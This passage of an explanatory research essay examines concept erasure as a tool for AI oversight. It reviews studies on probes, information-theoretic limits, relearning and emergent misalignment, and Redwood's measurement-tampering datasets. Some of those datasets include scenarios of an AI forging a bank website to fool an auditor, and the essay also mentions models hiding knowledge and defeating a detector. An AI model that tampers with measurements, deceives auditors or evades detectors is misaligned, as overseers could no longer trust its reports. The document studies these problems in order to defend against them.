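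The researchers therefore tested each edit with ten probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines with different settings) and reported the highest accuracy. They also checked whether a larger network could fit its own training examples. A flexible network can often memorize labels without learning anything that applies to new cases, so a failure to fit the training examples is stronger evidence that the two groups overlap. By the end of the full Obliviator procedure, the larger network's training accuracy was close to chance.

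The tests of MANCE were narrower. The final probe was a small neural network, the same kind of classifier that MANCE works against when making its edits, so a different kind might find more of the concept. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee the concept can't be recovered.

They also chose the best round of each iterative method using the same test examples they used to report results. With 2,400 test examples, accuracy can easily vary by a percentage point from sampling noise, so picking the round with accuracy closest to chance makes the leakage look smaller than it is. LEACE produces only one edit, so it gets no such advantage.

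When erasure is used for oversight, it is sensible to test it at least with the same kind of network that will read the edited representations, because the result can depend on the network. In the image experiments, QLEACE made the labels harder for a simple network to learn but easier for ConvNeXt.

#### Accuracy below chance

An edit can also reverse a concept without removing it. Suppose good-looking programs score +1 and bad-looking ones −1, and an edit overshoots and flips the signs. A probe trained before the edit now gets every program wrong. Reversing its answers would make them all correct, so the concept is still present, even though 0% accuracy may look like thorough erasure.

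Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, found a similar problem with probes trained after the edit. To test whether a language model still encodes a passage it once memorized, they trained a linear probe to distinguish several memorized passages from paraphrased versions, then tested it on a memorized passage left out of the probe's training. Their method trains the model to shrink the difference between the two kinds of text along the direction the probe uses. Afterwards, new probes got almost every label wrong, so the two kinds of text were still separable by reversing the probes' answers. Of the ten edits they checked, three looked successful by raw accuracy but not once they allowed for this reversal.

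They recommend reporting the larger of accuracy and one minus accuracy, so that an accuracy of 5% counts as 95%. With this correction, a useless probe scores above 50% on average, so they shuffled the labels 200 times to measure the corrected scores that luck alone would produce. In their main test on a small model, which takes the best score from several layers, 5% of the shuffled runs scored above 92.9%. A corrected accuracy of 90% would therefore not have been evidence that any information remained.

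A newly trained probe can do worse than guessing on held-out passages. Suppose an edit makes three memorized passages equal to their paraphrases on average, but the individual differences (memorized minus paraphrase) are +2, −1 and −1. If the first passage is held out, a probe trained on the other two learns that memorized text has lower scores, which is wrong for the first. If either of the others is held out, the remaining differences average +0.5, so the probe learns that memorized text has higher scores, which is wrong for the held-out passage.

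The probe gets all three passages wrong, so the corrected accuracy is 100%. But reversing its answers wouldn't help with a new passage, because the pattern exists only among the passages used to fit the edit. To avoid this false alarm, developers can fit the edit on one set of examples and train and test the probe on another.

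## What is lost when belief and truth usually agree

People are right about most things they can check, so "the engineer would call this program correct" is nearly the same label as "this program is correct". Because correctness predicts the engineer's verdict, an edit that removes everything that predicts her verdict must also remove most of what predicts correctness. This conflicts with the fourth premise of the argument for erasure, which is that the representation of truth survives the edit.

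### What a perfect edit can keep

Suppose an engineer has judged 200 programs. She approved 100, of which 95 are correct, and rejected 100, of which 95 are incorrect. The model's representation identifies each program exactly. An edit can hide her verdict completely by pairing each approved program with a rejected one and giving both the same representation. Anyone who sees the edited representation can tell which pair a program belongs to, but not which of the two it is.

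Information theory measures the loss in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one program among 200 takes 7.64 bits, and identifying one pair among 100 takes 6.64, so the edit removes one bit.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) contains a general version of this result. Let X be the original representation, Z the edited one and A the concept to erase. H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows A, and I(Z; X) is the amount that Z reveals about X. If the erasure is perfect, so that I(Z; A) = 0, then

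I(Z; X) = I(Z; X | A) ≤ H(X | A)

The edited representation Z can contain at most the information about X that the concept A doesn't supply. The information Z gives about X is the sum of what it gives about A, which is zero, and what it adds about X once A is known. This second part can't exceed the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible representations and that each one determines the concept. An edit reaches the limit if the original representation can be worked out from Z and A together, as in the example. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the analysis to continuous representations, assuming that a predictor can identify the concept without error.

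Losing one bit sounds harmless when a representation has thousands of numbers. But whether a program is correct is also a single bit, and the bound doesn't distinguish between that bit and any other. The pairs show what happens to it. At best, the edit matches correct programs with correct ones and incorrect with incorrect ones for as long as it can:

| Approved program | Rejected program | Number of pairs |
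|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 5 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 5 |
| Correct | Incorrect | 90 |

In 10 of the 100 pairs, a classifier can tell from the edited representation whether a program is correct. It has to guess in the other 90, so it can be right about at most 55% of the programs.

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, derived the limit for this kind of case. If Y is the truth and both labels have two values, the most that Z can reveal about Y while revealing nothing about A is

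H(Y) − Δ × H(A)

Δ is the share of approved programs that are correct minus the share of rejected programs that are correct. In the example, Δ = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and H(Y) and H(A) are both one bit, so 0.1 bits of information about the truth can survive. None would survive if the engineer were never wrong, and all of it could survive if her verdicts were unrelated to the truth.

The remaining tenth of a bit is useful because it lets a classifier reject all five incorrect programs that the engineer wrongly approved, since each is paired with another incorrect program. An edited representation may therefore work better as a second check on programs she has approved than as a replacement for her judgement.

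However, that depends on the edit pairing the right programs. If it had instead paired her five mistaken approvals with her five mistaken rejections, every pair would contain one correct and one incorrect program, and no information about correctness would survive. Both edits hide her verdict perfectly and lose exactly one bit overall. Saillenfest points out that infinitely many edits are optimal in this sense. *MUtE* chooses among them by assuming that changing the concept shifts a representation in a roughly constant direction, an assumption that may not hold for an engineer's beliefs.

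### Better models and methods

Existing methods often remove more information than erasing a concept requires. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They trained the compressed version to be independent of the concept, and the second half of the network to rebuild the original representation from that version and the concept label. On BERT's representations of biographies, this method hid gender almost completely (a classifier identified it about 56% of the time), while profession could still be predicted with about 74% accuracy. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy with Obliviator was about 61% when it used profession labels and 56% when it, like the autoencoder, did not.

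The loss also depends on the model. When Akbari and colleagues used Obliviator with profession labels to erase gender completely from a DeepSeek model's representations, accuracy on profession fell only mildly. They concluded that the losses seen with other models may come from how those models entangle gender and profession, rather than from a real-world link between the two.

This is less reassuring for human belief. The limit given by Zhao and colleagues' formula depends only on the labels, so a better model or a better edit can get closer to it but can't raise it. Simai and colleagues assume that the information to keep is independent of the concept being erased, and acknowledge that otherwise no edit can fully erase the concept and keep all the information. In their simulation, small departures from independence did correspondingly little harm. But when an engineer is right 95% of the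 time, what the engineer believes is very far from independent of what is true.

### Probes that pick up the wrong feature

Many erasure methods use a probe to locate the unwanted concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a probe can use features of a correlated task even when the concept can be predicted without them.

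In a deliberately easy case, some of the representation's numbers depend only on the concept and the rest only on the task, and the concept's numbers predict it perfectly. The probe is a max-margin classifier, which places the boundary between two groups of examples as far as possible from the nearest ones. If the task's numbers also separate the two groups among those nearest examples, the probe will give them some weight.

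For instance, let the first number be +1 for correct programs and −1 for incorrect ones, and let the second measure how good a program looks:

- Ordinary correct programs are at (1, 1) and ordinary incorrect ones at (−1, −1).
- A few very convincing fakes are at (−1, 3), and a few correct programs that look terrible are at (1, −3).

A probe for appearance could use the second number alone, which would put the nearest examples 1 unit from its boundary. Adding the two numbers also classifies every program's appearance correctly and puts the nearest examples 1.41 units away, so max-margin training chooses the sum. Projecting out that direction moves ordinary correct and incorrect programs to the same point, (0, 0), which removes the information about truth where truth agreed with appearance. The fakes, where the two disagreed, move to (−2, 2) and are still easy to identify by their appearance.

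Kumar and colleagues proved that later rounds of INLP can't undo this mixing, and that enough rounds can destroy the whole representation. They also proved that adversarial training can favor a representation that still contains the concept. Such a representation can be just as hard for the adversary to classify as one without the concept, while giving the task classifier a wider margin.

Their experiments began with classifiers that didn't use the unwanted concept, because each had been trained on examples with only one value of it. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. The researchers applied INLP to four tasks:

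- whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the concept to remove
- whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender as the concept
- whether a tweet is positive or negative, with the author's race as the concept
- whether a sentence contains a number word, with sentence length as the concept (an artificial dataset)

On the artificial dataset, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing, and did so faster when the task and the concept were more strongly correlated. The contradiction classifier also fell to random guessing in every version with any correlation between the two. On the tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

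Stopping early didn't solve the problem. When task and concept labels agreed on 80% of the artificial examples, the classifier's accuracy began to drop at about the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had ignored length. Adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words but left much of it, and on the tweets it made no significant difference.

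LEACE avoids one part of this problem, because it doesn't subtract along a classifier's direction. But it does remove the difference between the average approved program and the average rejected one, which includes correctness whenever approval and correctness are correlated. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. Erasing the background with LEACE lowered a bird classifier's accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background from 56.5% to 13.7%, while erasing it with INLP left accuracy at 27.9%. On one set of tweets, however, LEACE raised accuracy on the worst group from 39.2% to 50.5%.

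### Protecting a chosen task

If erasure damages a task that developers care about, they can tell the edit to protect it. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, developed a method for this called SPLICE. It looks for the smallest linear edit P that meets two conditions:

P Cov(X, A) = 0 and P Cov(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y)

LEACE imposes only the first condition, which stops linear classifiers from predicting the concept A. The second condition keeps the covariance between the representation and the task label Y unchanged. Both methods delete the same direction but rearrange what is left differently.

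In the earlier two-number example, a is a program's correctness and b is the engineer's verdict (each +1 or −1). For the 200 programs above, a and b have a correlation of 0.9. LEACE leaves a − 0.9b, which is 0.1 for approved correct programs, −0.1 for rejected incorrect ones and −1.9 for fakes. SPLICE leaves the same quantity divided by 0.19, which gives about 0.53, −0.53 and −10. This restores the original covariance with the truth, but only by rescaling what LEACE left, so it recovers nothing that was lost.

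Holstege and colleagues proved a general version of this. If developers train a new linear classifier after the edit, with no penalty on large weights, it makes the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE. SPLICE can help if training penalizes large weights, because a stretched signal needs smaller weights. It can also help if developers keep using a classifier they trained before the edit.

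In the experiments, SPLICE did better than LEACE at identifying professors from biographies as the correlation between profession and gender increased. It also worked well inside language models. The researchers wanted Llama 2 7B to choose between "he" and "she" using facts (a waitress is a woman) and not stereotypes (plumbers are men). They estimated how much the odds of "he" grew for each one-point increase in a profession's stereotype score and factual score:

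| Edit | Effect of stereotype | Effect of fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 times | 15.71 times |
| LEACE | 0.85 times | 12.14 times |
| SPLICE | 0.79 times | 24.27 times |

A value of 1 means no effect, so both edits nearly removed the stereotype, but only SPLICE preserved the factual effect, and it even made that effect stronger. SPLICE sometimes fails when applied to a model's middle layers, and Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when it should beat LEACE.

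On Waterbirds, Pont and Garth got a worst-group accuracy of 13.7% with this method, the same as with LEACE. They raised LEACE's result to 74.5% by first training a transformation that kept bird and background predictable but reduced how much erasing one would damage the other. Training it requires labels for both the bird and the background.

### The missing labels

To be useful in overseeing AI, SPLICE would have to protect the ability to tell what is true. That would require truth labels, and developers have reliable ones mainly for cases that people can check. In those cases the engineer's verdict and the truth are the same label, so Cov(X, A) and Cov(X, Y) are identical. No edit can both delete and preserve the same direction, and the SPLICE theorem explicitly excludes this situation.

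To separate the two covariances, developers need labeled examples of programs the engineer misjudged. Erasure was attractive because developers lacked those labels, and if they had enough of them, they could train the classifier on them instead. Task-preserving erasure is therefore circular if it requires truth labels for the same hard cases the classifier is supposed to judge.

The objection is weaker if a small number of expensive labels is enough. A company might pay experts to spend a week on each of a few hundred programs, use the results to estimate which direction to protect, and apply the edit to millions of others. This assumes that the mistakes experts can find in a week lie in the same direction as the ones they can't find at all. Developers can't test that assumption with the expert labels, and they would still have to show that using the labels for erasure works better than using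 them as training data.

### Using cases where belief and truth differ

Developers can try to define the concept with examples in which belief changes and truth doesn't. Kumar and colleagues suggest counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an input that differ only in the unwanted concept. For code, one version might have confident comments and tidy variable names, while the other has neither but runs identically. If the engineer approves only the first, the difference between the two representations reflects what changed her mind and not correctness, which is the same in both.

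This requires only her verdict on both versions and a guarantee that the change didn't affect how the program runs. Nobody has to know whether the program is correct. But the pairs cover only the influences that developers thought to vary. Better comments don't explain why she never checks for integer overflow, so an edit based on comments may leave that blind spot in place. Kumar and colleagues likewise note that the result depends on how diverse the pairs are.

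After an edit defined this way, her verdict on ordinary programs could still be predicted from correctness. That is the desired result, although the edit would fail a standard test of erasure.

### Balancing the data

Another option is to fit the edit on a sample in which approved and rejected programs are equally likely to be correct. Δ is then zero, and removing the verdict doesn't require removing the truth. The tweet experiment by Akbari and colleagues supports this indirectly, because more skewed samples led to larger losses. They think part of the reason is that a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of how strongly the representation depends on the concept.

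Balancing requires truth labels for every group, including the engineer's mistakes. With 2,000 programs and the same 95% agreement, she would have wrongly approved 50 and wrongly rejected 50. Keeping 50 programs from each of the four groups leaves only 200, and someone has to determine the truth about far more than 200 to find them. Giving the rare cases more weight avoids discarding data but requires the same labels. Putting random stated opinions in prompts would provide balance with almost no extra work, if erasing a stated belief also erased the beliefs that a model infers.

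### Removing less than everything

Developers can also accept some leakage. Zhao and colleagues derived the trade-off for predictions scored by squared error, where the useful measure is the share of a label's variance that can be predicted. For a correlation of 0.9, their formula gives these limits:

| Belief left predictable | Truth predictable, at most |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 25% | 68% |
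| 81% | 100% |

The first small concession helps most. A representation that fully preserves the truth must leave 81% of the variance in belief predictable (last row). In the 200-program example, a perfect truth classifier predicts the engineer's verdict with 95% accuracy, so an edit that lowers this accuracy to 50% makes a perfect truth classifier impossible.

Developers could therefore estimate how often the engineer is right by checking a random sample of her verdicts, then stop erasing when a probe's accuracy in predicting her verdict falls to that rate. This takes far fewer truth labels than balancing does.

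But the target doesn't specify which information should remain, only how much. If a probe has 95% accuracy, the representation could contain nothing about the engineer's opinion beyond the truth, or it could just as well contain a slightly noisy copy of her opinion. Kumar and colleagues found a similar ambiguity after adversarial training, when a probe's accuracy on negation words stopped falling at a level that depended on how often the task and concept labels agreed. Successful removal would have left similar accuracy, but the classifier was still relying on the negation words. They discovered this by testing it on examples where the two labels disagreed. The same test for an engineer's beliefs would need programs that somebody knows she misjudged.

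## Whether the erased information comes back

The fifth premise of the argument for erasure is that information about what people believe does not return when developers train the classifier. An edit changes the numbers at one point in a network, and three things can undo its effect. Later layers may rebuild the concept from what remains, a stronger classifier may detect traces that a linear one cannot, and further training may teach the network to represent the concept again.

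### Later layers can rebuild a concept

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether information erased from one layer of BERT reappears in later layers. They used INLP to remove a grammatical property from one layer, ran the rest of the network as usual, and trained a new probe on each later layer. One of the properties was a word's part of speech, in 12 categories such as noun and verb.

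Recovery depended on whether BERT could see the word. When it could, removing part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 percentage points, while removing it from the upper layers lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. When the researchers hid the word, so that BERT had to infer it from the context, the information was harder to recover after removal from the lower layers. After removal from the second layer, later probes were 32.7% to 42.1% accurate, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common category.

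A likely explanation is that a visible word nearly determines its part of speech. "The" is a determiner in almost any sentence, so a layer that still encodes the word can recompute the category. Similarly, a model that still has a program's code can recompute what an engineer would think of it.

INLP also leaves nonlinear information behind, which later layers can convert into linear form. In the earlier exclusive-or example, two hidden units were enough to do this. Some information may also have returned from the special markers that BERT adds to each text, because Elazar and colleagues didn't edit them.

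LEACE doesn't prevent rebuilding either. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent after the first block of a network. A linear probe predicted 90.3% of the variance in this measure before the edit and none immediately after it. One attention step later, a new probe predicted 90.9%, compared with 91.2% in the unedited network. As a side effect, the edit made redshift harder to predict, and about half of that loss remained at the end of the network. The experiment doesn't show whether the network recomputed the same representation or formed a different one.

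Even if a concept returns, the network may not use it. A linear probe on BERT's final layer could tell with 85.1% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but Elazar and colleagues found that removing this information didn't make BERT any worse at predicting words. Removing part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. If a probe finds an engineer's belief in a later layer, a classifier could use that belief, but developers need a separate test to find out whether the classifier does.

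### Erasing a concept at every layer

If later layers can rebuild a concept, developers can erase it again at each one. *LEACE* introduced a procedure for this called concept scrubbing:

1. Collect the representations that enter the first layer, and fit a LEACE edit to them.
2. Apply the edit, then run the layer on the edited representations.
3. Fit a new edit to the representations that enter the next layer, and continue in this way to the last layer.

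Developers have to fit the edits in layer order, because each edit changes what all the later layers receive. If they fitted every edit on the unedited network and then applied them together, the later edits might miss part of the concept. INLP isn't suitable for scrubbing because it removes so many directions that applying it at several layers turns the model's output into gibberish.

Belrose and colleagues tested scrubbing by removing part-of-speech information from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia. They fitted the edits on about four million tokens (words or pieces of words), which a separate program had labeled by part of speech, and measured the loss on another four million. The loss is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so a lower loss means better predictions.

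| Model | No edit | Random directions erased | LEACE at every layer | SAL at every layer | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing with LEACE multiplied the loss by about 2.5 in the smallest LLaMA model and by five in the largest Pythia model. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a method that uses only each token's frequency (last column).

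Some of this drop in performance is unavoidable, since a model that can't tell nouns from verbs will be bad at predicting words. But some of it probably comes from losing other information. SAL (spectral attribute removal), an older method that also equalizes the group means but doesn't adjust for correlations between features, reduced performance much more than LEACE did. Belrose and colleagues concluded that SAL does more damage to other information.

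They scrubbed only concepts broader than a person's beliefs, and they list narrower ones for future work. Predicting text probably depends less on an engineer's opinion of a program than on grammar, so scrubbing her opinion might harm the model's predictions less. But each layer's edit would also remove some information about whether the program is correct. If later layers rebuilt that information, the next edit would remove it again.

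### Edits that leave a trace of the label

LEACE leaves nonlinear information in place, and small neural networks can often recover it, as He and colleagues found with photographs. But LEACE can't create new information about a concept. It computes each edit from the representation alone, so two programs that share a representation before the edit still share one afterwards.

An edit that uses the true label doesn't have this protection. EleutherAI derived the smallest edit of this kind, which it calls Oracle LEACE. If two groups are equally common, the edit moves every example in each group halfway towards the other group's average:

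- approved programs: x′ = x − δ/2
- rejected programs: x′ = x + δ/2

Here δ is the average representation of approved programs minus the average representation of rejected ones.

Suppose the representation is a single number, 1 for programs with comments and 0 for programs without. The engineer approves half of the programs, and 75% of the approved programs have comments, compared with 25% of the rejected ones. The average is 0.75 for approved programs and 0.25 for rejected ones, so δ is 0.5. The edit subtracts 0.25 from the number for every approved program and adds 0.25 to the number for every rejected one.

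| Engineer's verdict | Comments | Original number | Edited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Yes | 1 | 0.75 |
| Approved | No | 0 | −0.25 |
| Rejected | Yes | 1 | 1.25 |
| Rejected | No | 0 | 0.25 |

Both groups now average 0.5, so the edit meets the condition for linear guardedness. But each of the four numbers now belongs to just one verdict, so a flexible classifier can get every verdict right, compared with only 75% before the edit. Ordinary LEACE would have given every program the number 0.5, which no classifier could use to tell the verdicts apart.

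In preliminary experiments at EleutherAI, deep networks trained from scratch on data edited with the true labels were often better at extracting the erased concept than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore advises against training deep networks on such data. It suspects that the edit is most useful for a frozen model, which cannot adapt to the traces the edit leaves.

This mistake would be particularly bad in oversight, because developers who used the engineer's verdicts to edit a deep classifier's training data could end up writing those verdicts into its inputs. Ordinary LEACE is safer, and Quirke and Belrose concluded that it reliably makes features harder for a network to learn. With enough data, though, a network can still learn them.

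### A new probe on a frozen model

Erased information has the fewest ways to return when developers use a new linear probe on a frozen model. The model's weights don't change, so it can't learn another way to represent the engineer's belief. If developers edit the same layer that the probe reads, there are also no layers between the edit and the probe that could rebuild the belief.

Retraining the classifier can bring back much of its dependence on an erased concept. In the *LEACE* experiment with biographies, erasing gender reduced the combined gap between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the edited representations, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement.

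LEACE's guarantee doesn't apply within a single profession, so the refitted classifier may have relied on differences between women and men that remained within professions. PACE also trains its probe after the edit, so 0.158 is probably the better guide to what would happen in oversight.

### Fine-tuning with directions removed

Developers can also fine-tune the whole network into a classifier, which changes its representations during training. The best evidence about erasure in this setting comes from research on emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

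Helena Casademunt and five colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. Developers compare a model before and after a harmful fine-tune to find the unwanted directions, then repeat the fine-tune while projecting those directions out of the activations. They stop projecting when training ends. They hope the model learns to do the task without the unwanted concept and so won't need it afterwards. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the method reduced misalignment by about a factor of ten. But developers can find the directions only if they already have a model that has learned the unwanted behavior.

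Nadaf tested a version that doesn't require such a model. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same responses twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. He extracted up to four directions from these differences at each of three layers.

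He then fine-tuned the model on reckless financial advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When he projected out the extracted directions throughout training and stopped projecting them out before testing, none of its answers were misaligned. Projecting out the same number of random directions gave a rate of 27.5%.

The timing mattered, because projecting the directions out of a model that was already misaligned removed only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also edited the finished model's weights to stop them writing to those directions. An equally small push along the directions still made the model misaligned, and about 97% of the representation had re-formed in the space the edit was supposed to clear.

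However, projecting out the directions during training also eliminated the behavior the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The share of financial answers that gave reckless advice fell from 90.2% to zero. Nadaf couldn't tell whether he had removed a tendency towards misalignment or the model's ability to play any bad character. The two measures also use the same alignment scores, so they would tend to move together. Developers who erased a direction for human belief might similarly end up with a classifier that no longer relied on belief but had also failed to learn the task.

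### When training continues

A penalty is gentler than a projection, but training can find a way around it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features in layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause and repair misalignment. They then fine-tuned the original model on incorrect financial advice, with an added penalty whenever one of these features moved in the harmful direction. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

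max(0, new activation − original activation)²

If the original activation is 2, an increase to 5 adds 9 to the penalty and a decrease to 1 adds nothing. A weight, λ, sets how much the penalty matters compared with the ordinary training loss.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A very strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Averaged over six kinds of bad training data, a more moderate penalty reduced misalignment by 93%, increased incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points and had little effect on the task being taught.

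Those results come from training that went through the data once. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer with the same penalty, misalignment gradually returned, even at high values of λ. They ran several tests to find out how:

- They froze all the layers after layer 20, and misalignment still returned, so the model didn't need to change those layers.
- They replaced the activations at layer 20 with the original model's while the model generated its answers. The misalignment disappeared, which suggests that the harmful signal was already present at that layer.
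- They repeated their search for harmful features and found new ones in the same layer. Penalizing these as well as the original 20 kept misalignment lower.

The most likely explanation is that training moved the behavior to directions that the penalty didn't cover. Nadaf reports that misalignment did not return in a second pass through the data when he used a full projection, but that was a short test on one model. He also describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the harmful direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

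A model that rarely gives misaligned answers to standard questions may also be misaligned only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three other remedies, including mixing harmless examples into the training data. All three reduced or eliminated misalignment on the usual questions, but it returned when the prompts resembled the training data. For example, a model whose training data contained only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when asked to format them as Python strings. The study didn't test ablation, but it suggests that developers who erase human belief should also test the classifier on programs similar to the ones the engineer labeled.

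Training may push harder to bring a concept back in oversight than in these experiments. If the engineer makes learnable mistakes in the training labels, longer training would keep rewarding any new way of representing what she believes. If all her labels are correct, a classifier can reach a low loss without access to her belief.

### Relearning deleted facts

Research on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model's weights, tests more directly whether erased information returns. In a relearning test, researchers remove a model's knowledge of a topic, fine-tune the model on a small amount of text about that topic, and measure how much of the knowledge comes back.

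Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, ran this test on 18 topics, including Harry Potter and World War II. They suspected that existing methods fail partly by editing only the middle of the network and ignoring token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. Their method, EMBER, finds directions shared by the embeddings of tokens related to a topic, then subtracts those directions from the embeddings. It changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each topic.

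They combined EMBER with three methods that edit the middle of the network. RMU pushes the model's representations of the topic towards random values, CRISP trains the model to suppress features that the topic activates, and SNMF removes directions from the weights. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. Before any edit, the model scored 84.4%.

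| Method | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

RMU alone seemed to have removed the topics completely, but a little training restored most of the lost accuracy. Adding EMBER barely changed RMU's score right after erasure but lowered its score after relearning by 23 points. Testing only before relearning therefore wouldn't have shown which version was more durable.

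Looking inside the model doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a readout that uses a model's activations to identify which of several answers the model recognizes as correct. The readout still worked when models were hiding what they knew. After unlearning, it fell to about the level for questions the models could never answer, although Dingeto notes that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. A system trained against a detector may also learn to defeat it, as Dingeto acknowledges of this readout.

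These results apply only partly to human belief. A model has to store the name of a character's school somewhere, because it can't deduce the name from a question about the character. If an edit really deletes the name, the model needs new data to recover it. But a model can infer what an engineer would think of a program by combining the program's code with general knowledge about people. Deleting one stored representation of the engineer's belief leaves the code and that knowledge in place, so the model may recover the belief more easily than it would a deleted fact.

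When EMBER erases facts about a topic, it also has specific embeddings to edit, because words such as "Hogwarts" belong almost entirely to one topic. Human belief has no such vocabulary, since people hold beliefs about everything. Editing embeddings may therefore protect less well against the return of information about human beliefs than against the return of facts.

Developers who erase belief have one advantage, though, because they can apply an activation edit every time they run the classifier, whereas relearning tests let training change the edited weights. If they also freeze the model, its representations stay as they were when they fitted the edit. If they fine-tune the model, a fixed edit may gradually stop covering the directions that represent belief, as the penalty did in the longer runs by Ustaomeroglu and Qu.

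## A direct test on tampered measurements

Most of the experiments so far erased gender, grammar or facts about topics such as Harry Potter. PACE comes closer to the oversight problem. It removes information about how good a case looks, and the probe must then identify which of the good-looking cases are really good.

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, built four text datasets to test PACE and other ways of detecting tampering. Each example describes some actions and comes with several yes-or-no measurements of whether a good outcome occurred. As in the earlier two-number example, the measurements match the truth in the trusted set but may not in the untrusted set. The detection method gets no information about which ones are wrong. This setup imitates an AI that first learns from human demonstrations, which people understand, and is then trained for higher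 rewards until people can no longer follow what it does.

The researchers know the true outcomes and use them for the final test. They take the examples whose measurements all look good and calculate the probability that a randomly chosen real positive scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one. This probability is the AUROC, and an AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

Examples that look bad don't count towards the score. Roger and colleagues argue that rejecting a correct program that looks wrong does little harm, because it encourages an AI to write programs that are correct and look correct. Accepting a fake, by contrast, rewards tampering. This rule suits PACE, because in the earlier two-number example PACE separated real from fake among good-looking programs but ranked programs poorly overall.

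### The four datasets

The diamond-in-a-vault dataset is a set of short Python programs based on ARC's story. Each program creates a vault, a list containing a diamond. Code for a "protector" then takes one to four actions, and code for a "robber" takes three to five. The outcome is good if the diamond is still in the list at the end. Three measurements check whether the shiniest object in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether the hardest is as hard as one, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

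The researchers wrote 29 easy action templates and 76 hard ones. Easy actions never produce a positive measurement once the diamond is gone, and trusted programs use only easy actions. Each of the eight versions of the dataset leaves out a random quarter of the hard actions.

GPT-4 wrote the generated stories, which are about an AI that has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. Each story includes the AI's plan but not what happens afterwards. GPT-4 then predicted what an auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, phoning the bank and examining the transactions. It separately predicted whether the money would really be in the account. In some stories the AI plans to fool the auditor, such as by forging a copy of the bank's website. To make the task harder, the researchers included profitable plans that merely sound like tampering because they involve hacking or forgery. All the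 trusted stories are in very simple English.

Each example in the text properties dataset contains a passage from the web and a list of rules for rewriting it, such as "if the content is technical, add ranting". If the passage meets the last condition on the list, the rewrite should add joy, predictions about the future and a reference to a movie. The measurements are GPT-4's judgments of whether the rewritten passage contains these three things, and the task is to determine whether the original passage met the last condition. In a fake positive, the original passage didn't meet that condition, but other rules on the list added similar material. Roger and colleagues call this dataset "very artificial and convoluted".

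The function correctness task is the most similar to the example of the engineer who judges programs. Each example has a problem description, a function and five to ten test cases. The measurements are whether the function passes each test, and the truth is whether it is correct. For instance, a function that should add x and y but returns 2x would pass every test if the only tests were 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Trusted functions have at most four lines, and the researchers removed any short function that passed some tests despite being wrong.

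| Dataset | Base model | Training examples | Share that are trusted | Share of fakes among good-looking untrusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | CodeGen 350M | 25,000 per version | 20% | 20% |
| Generated stories | Pythia 1.4B | 3,825 | 11% | 45% |
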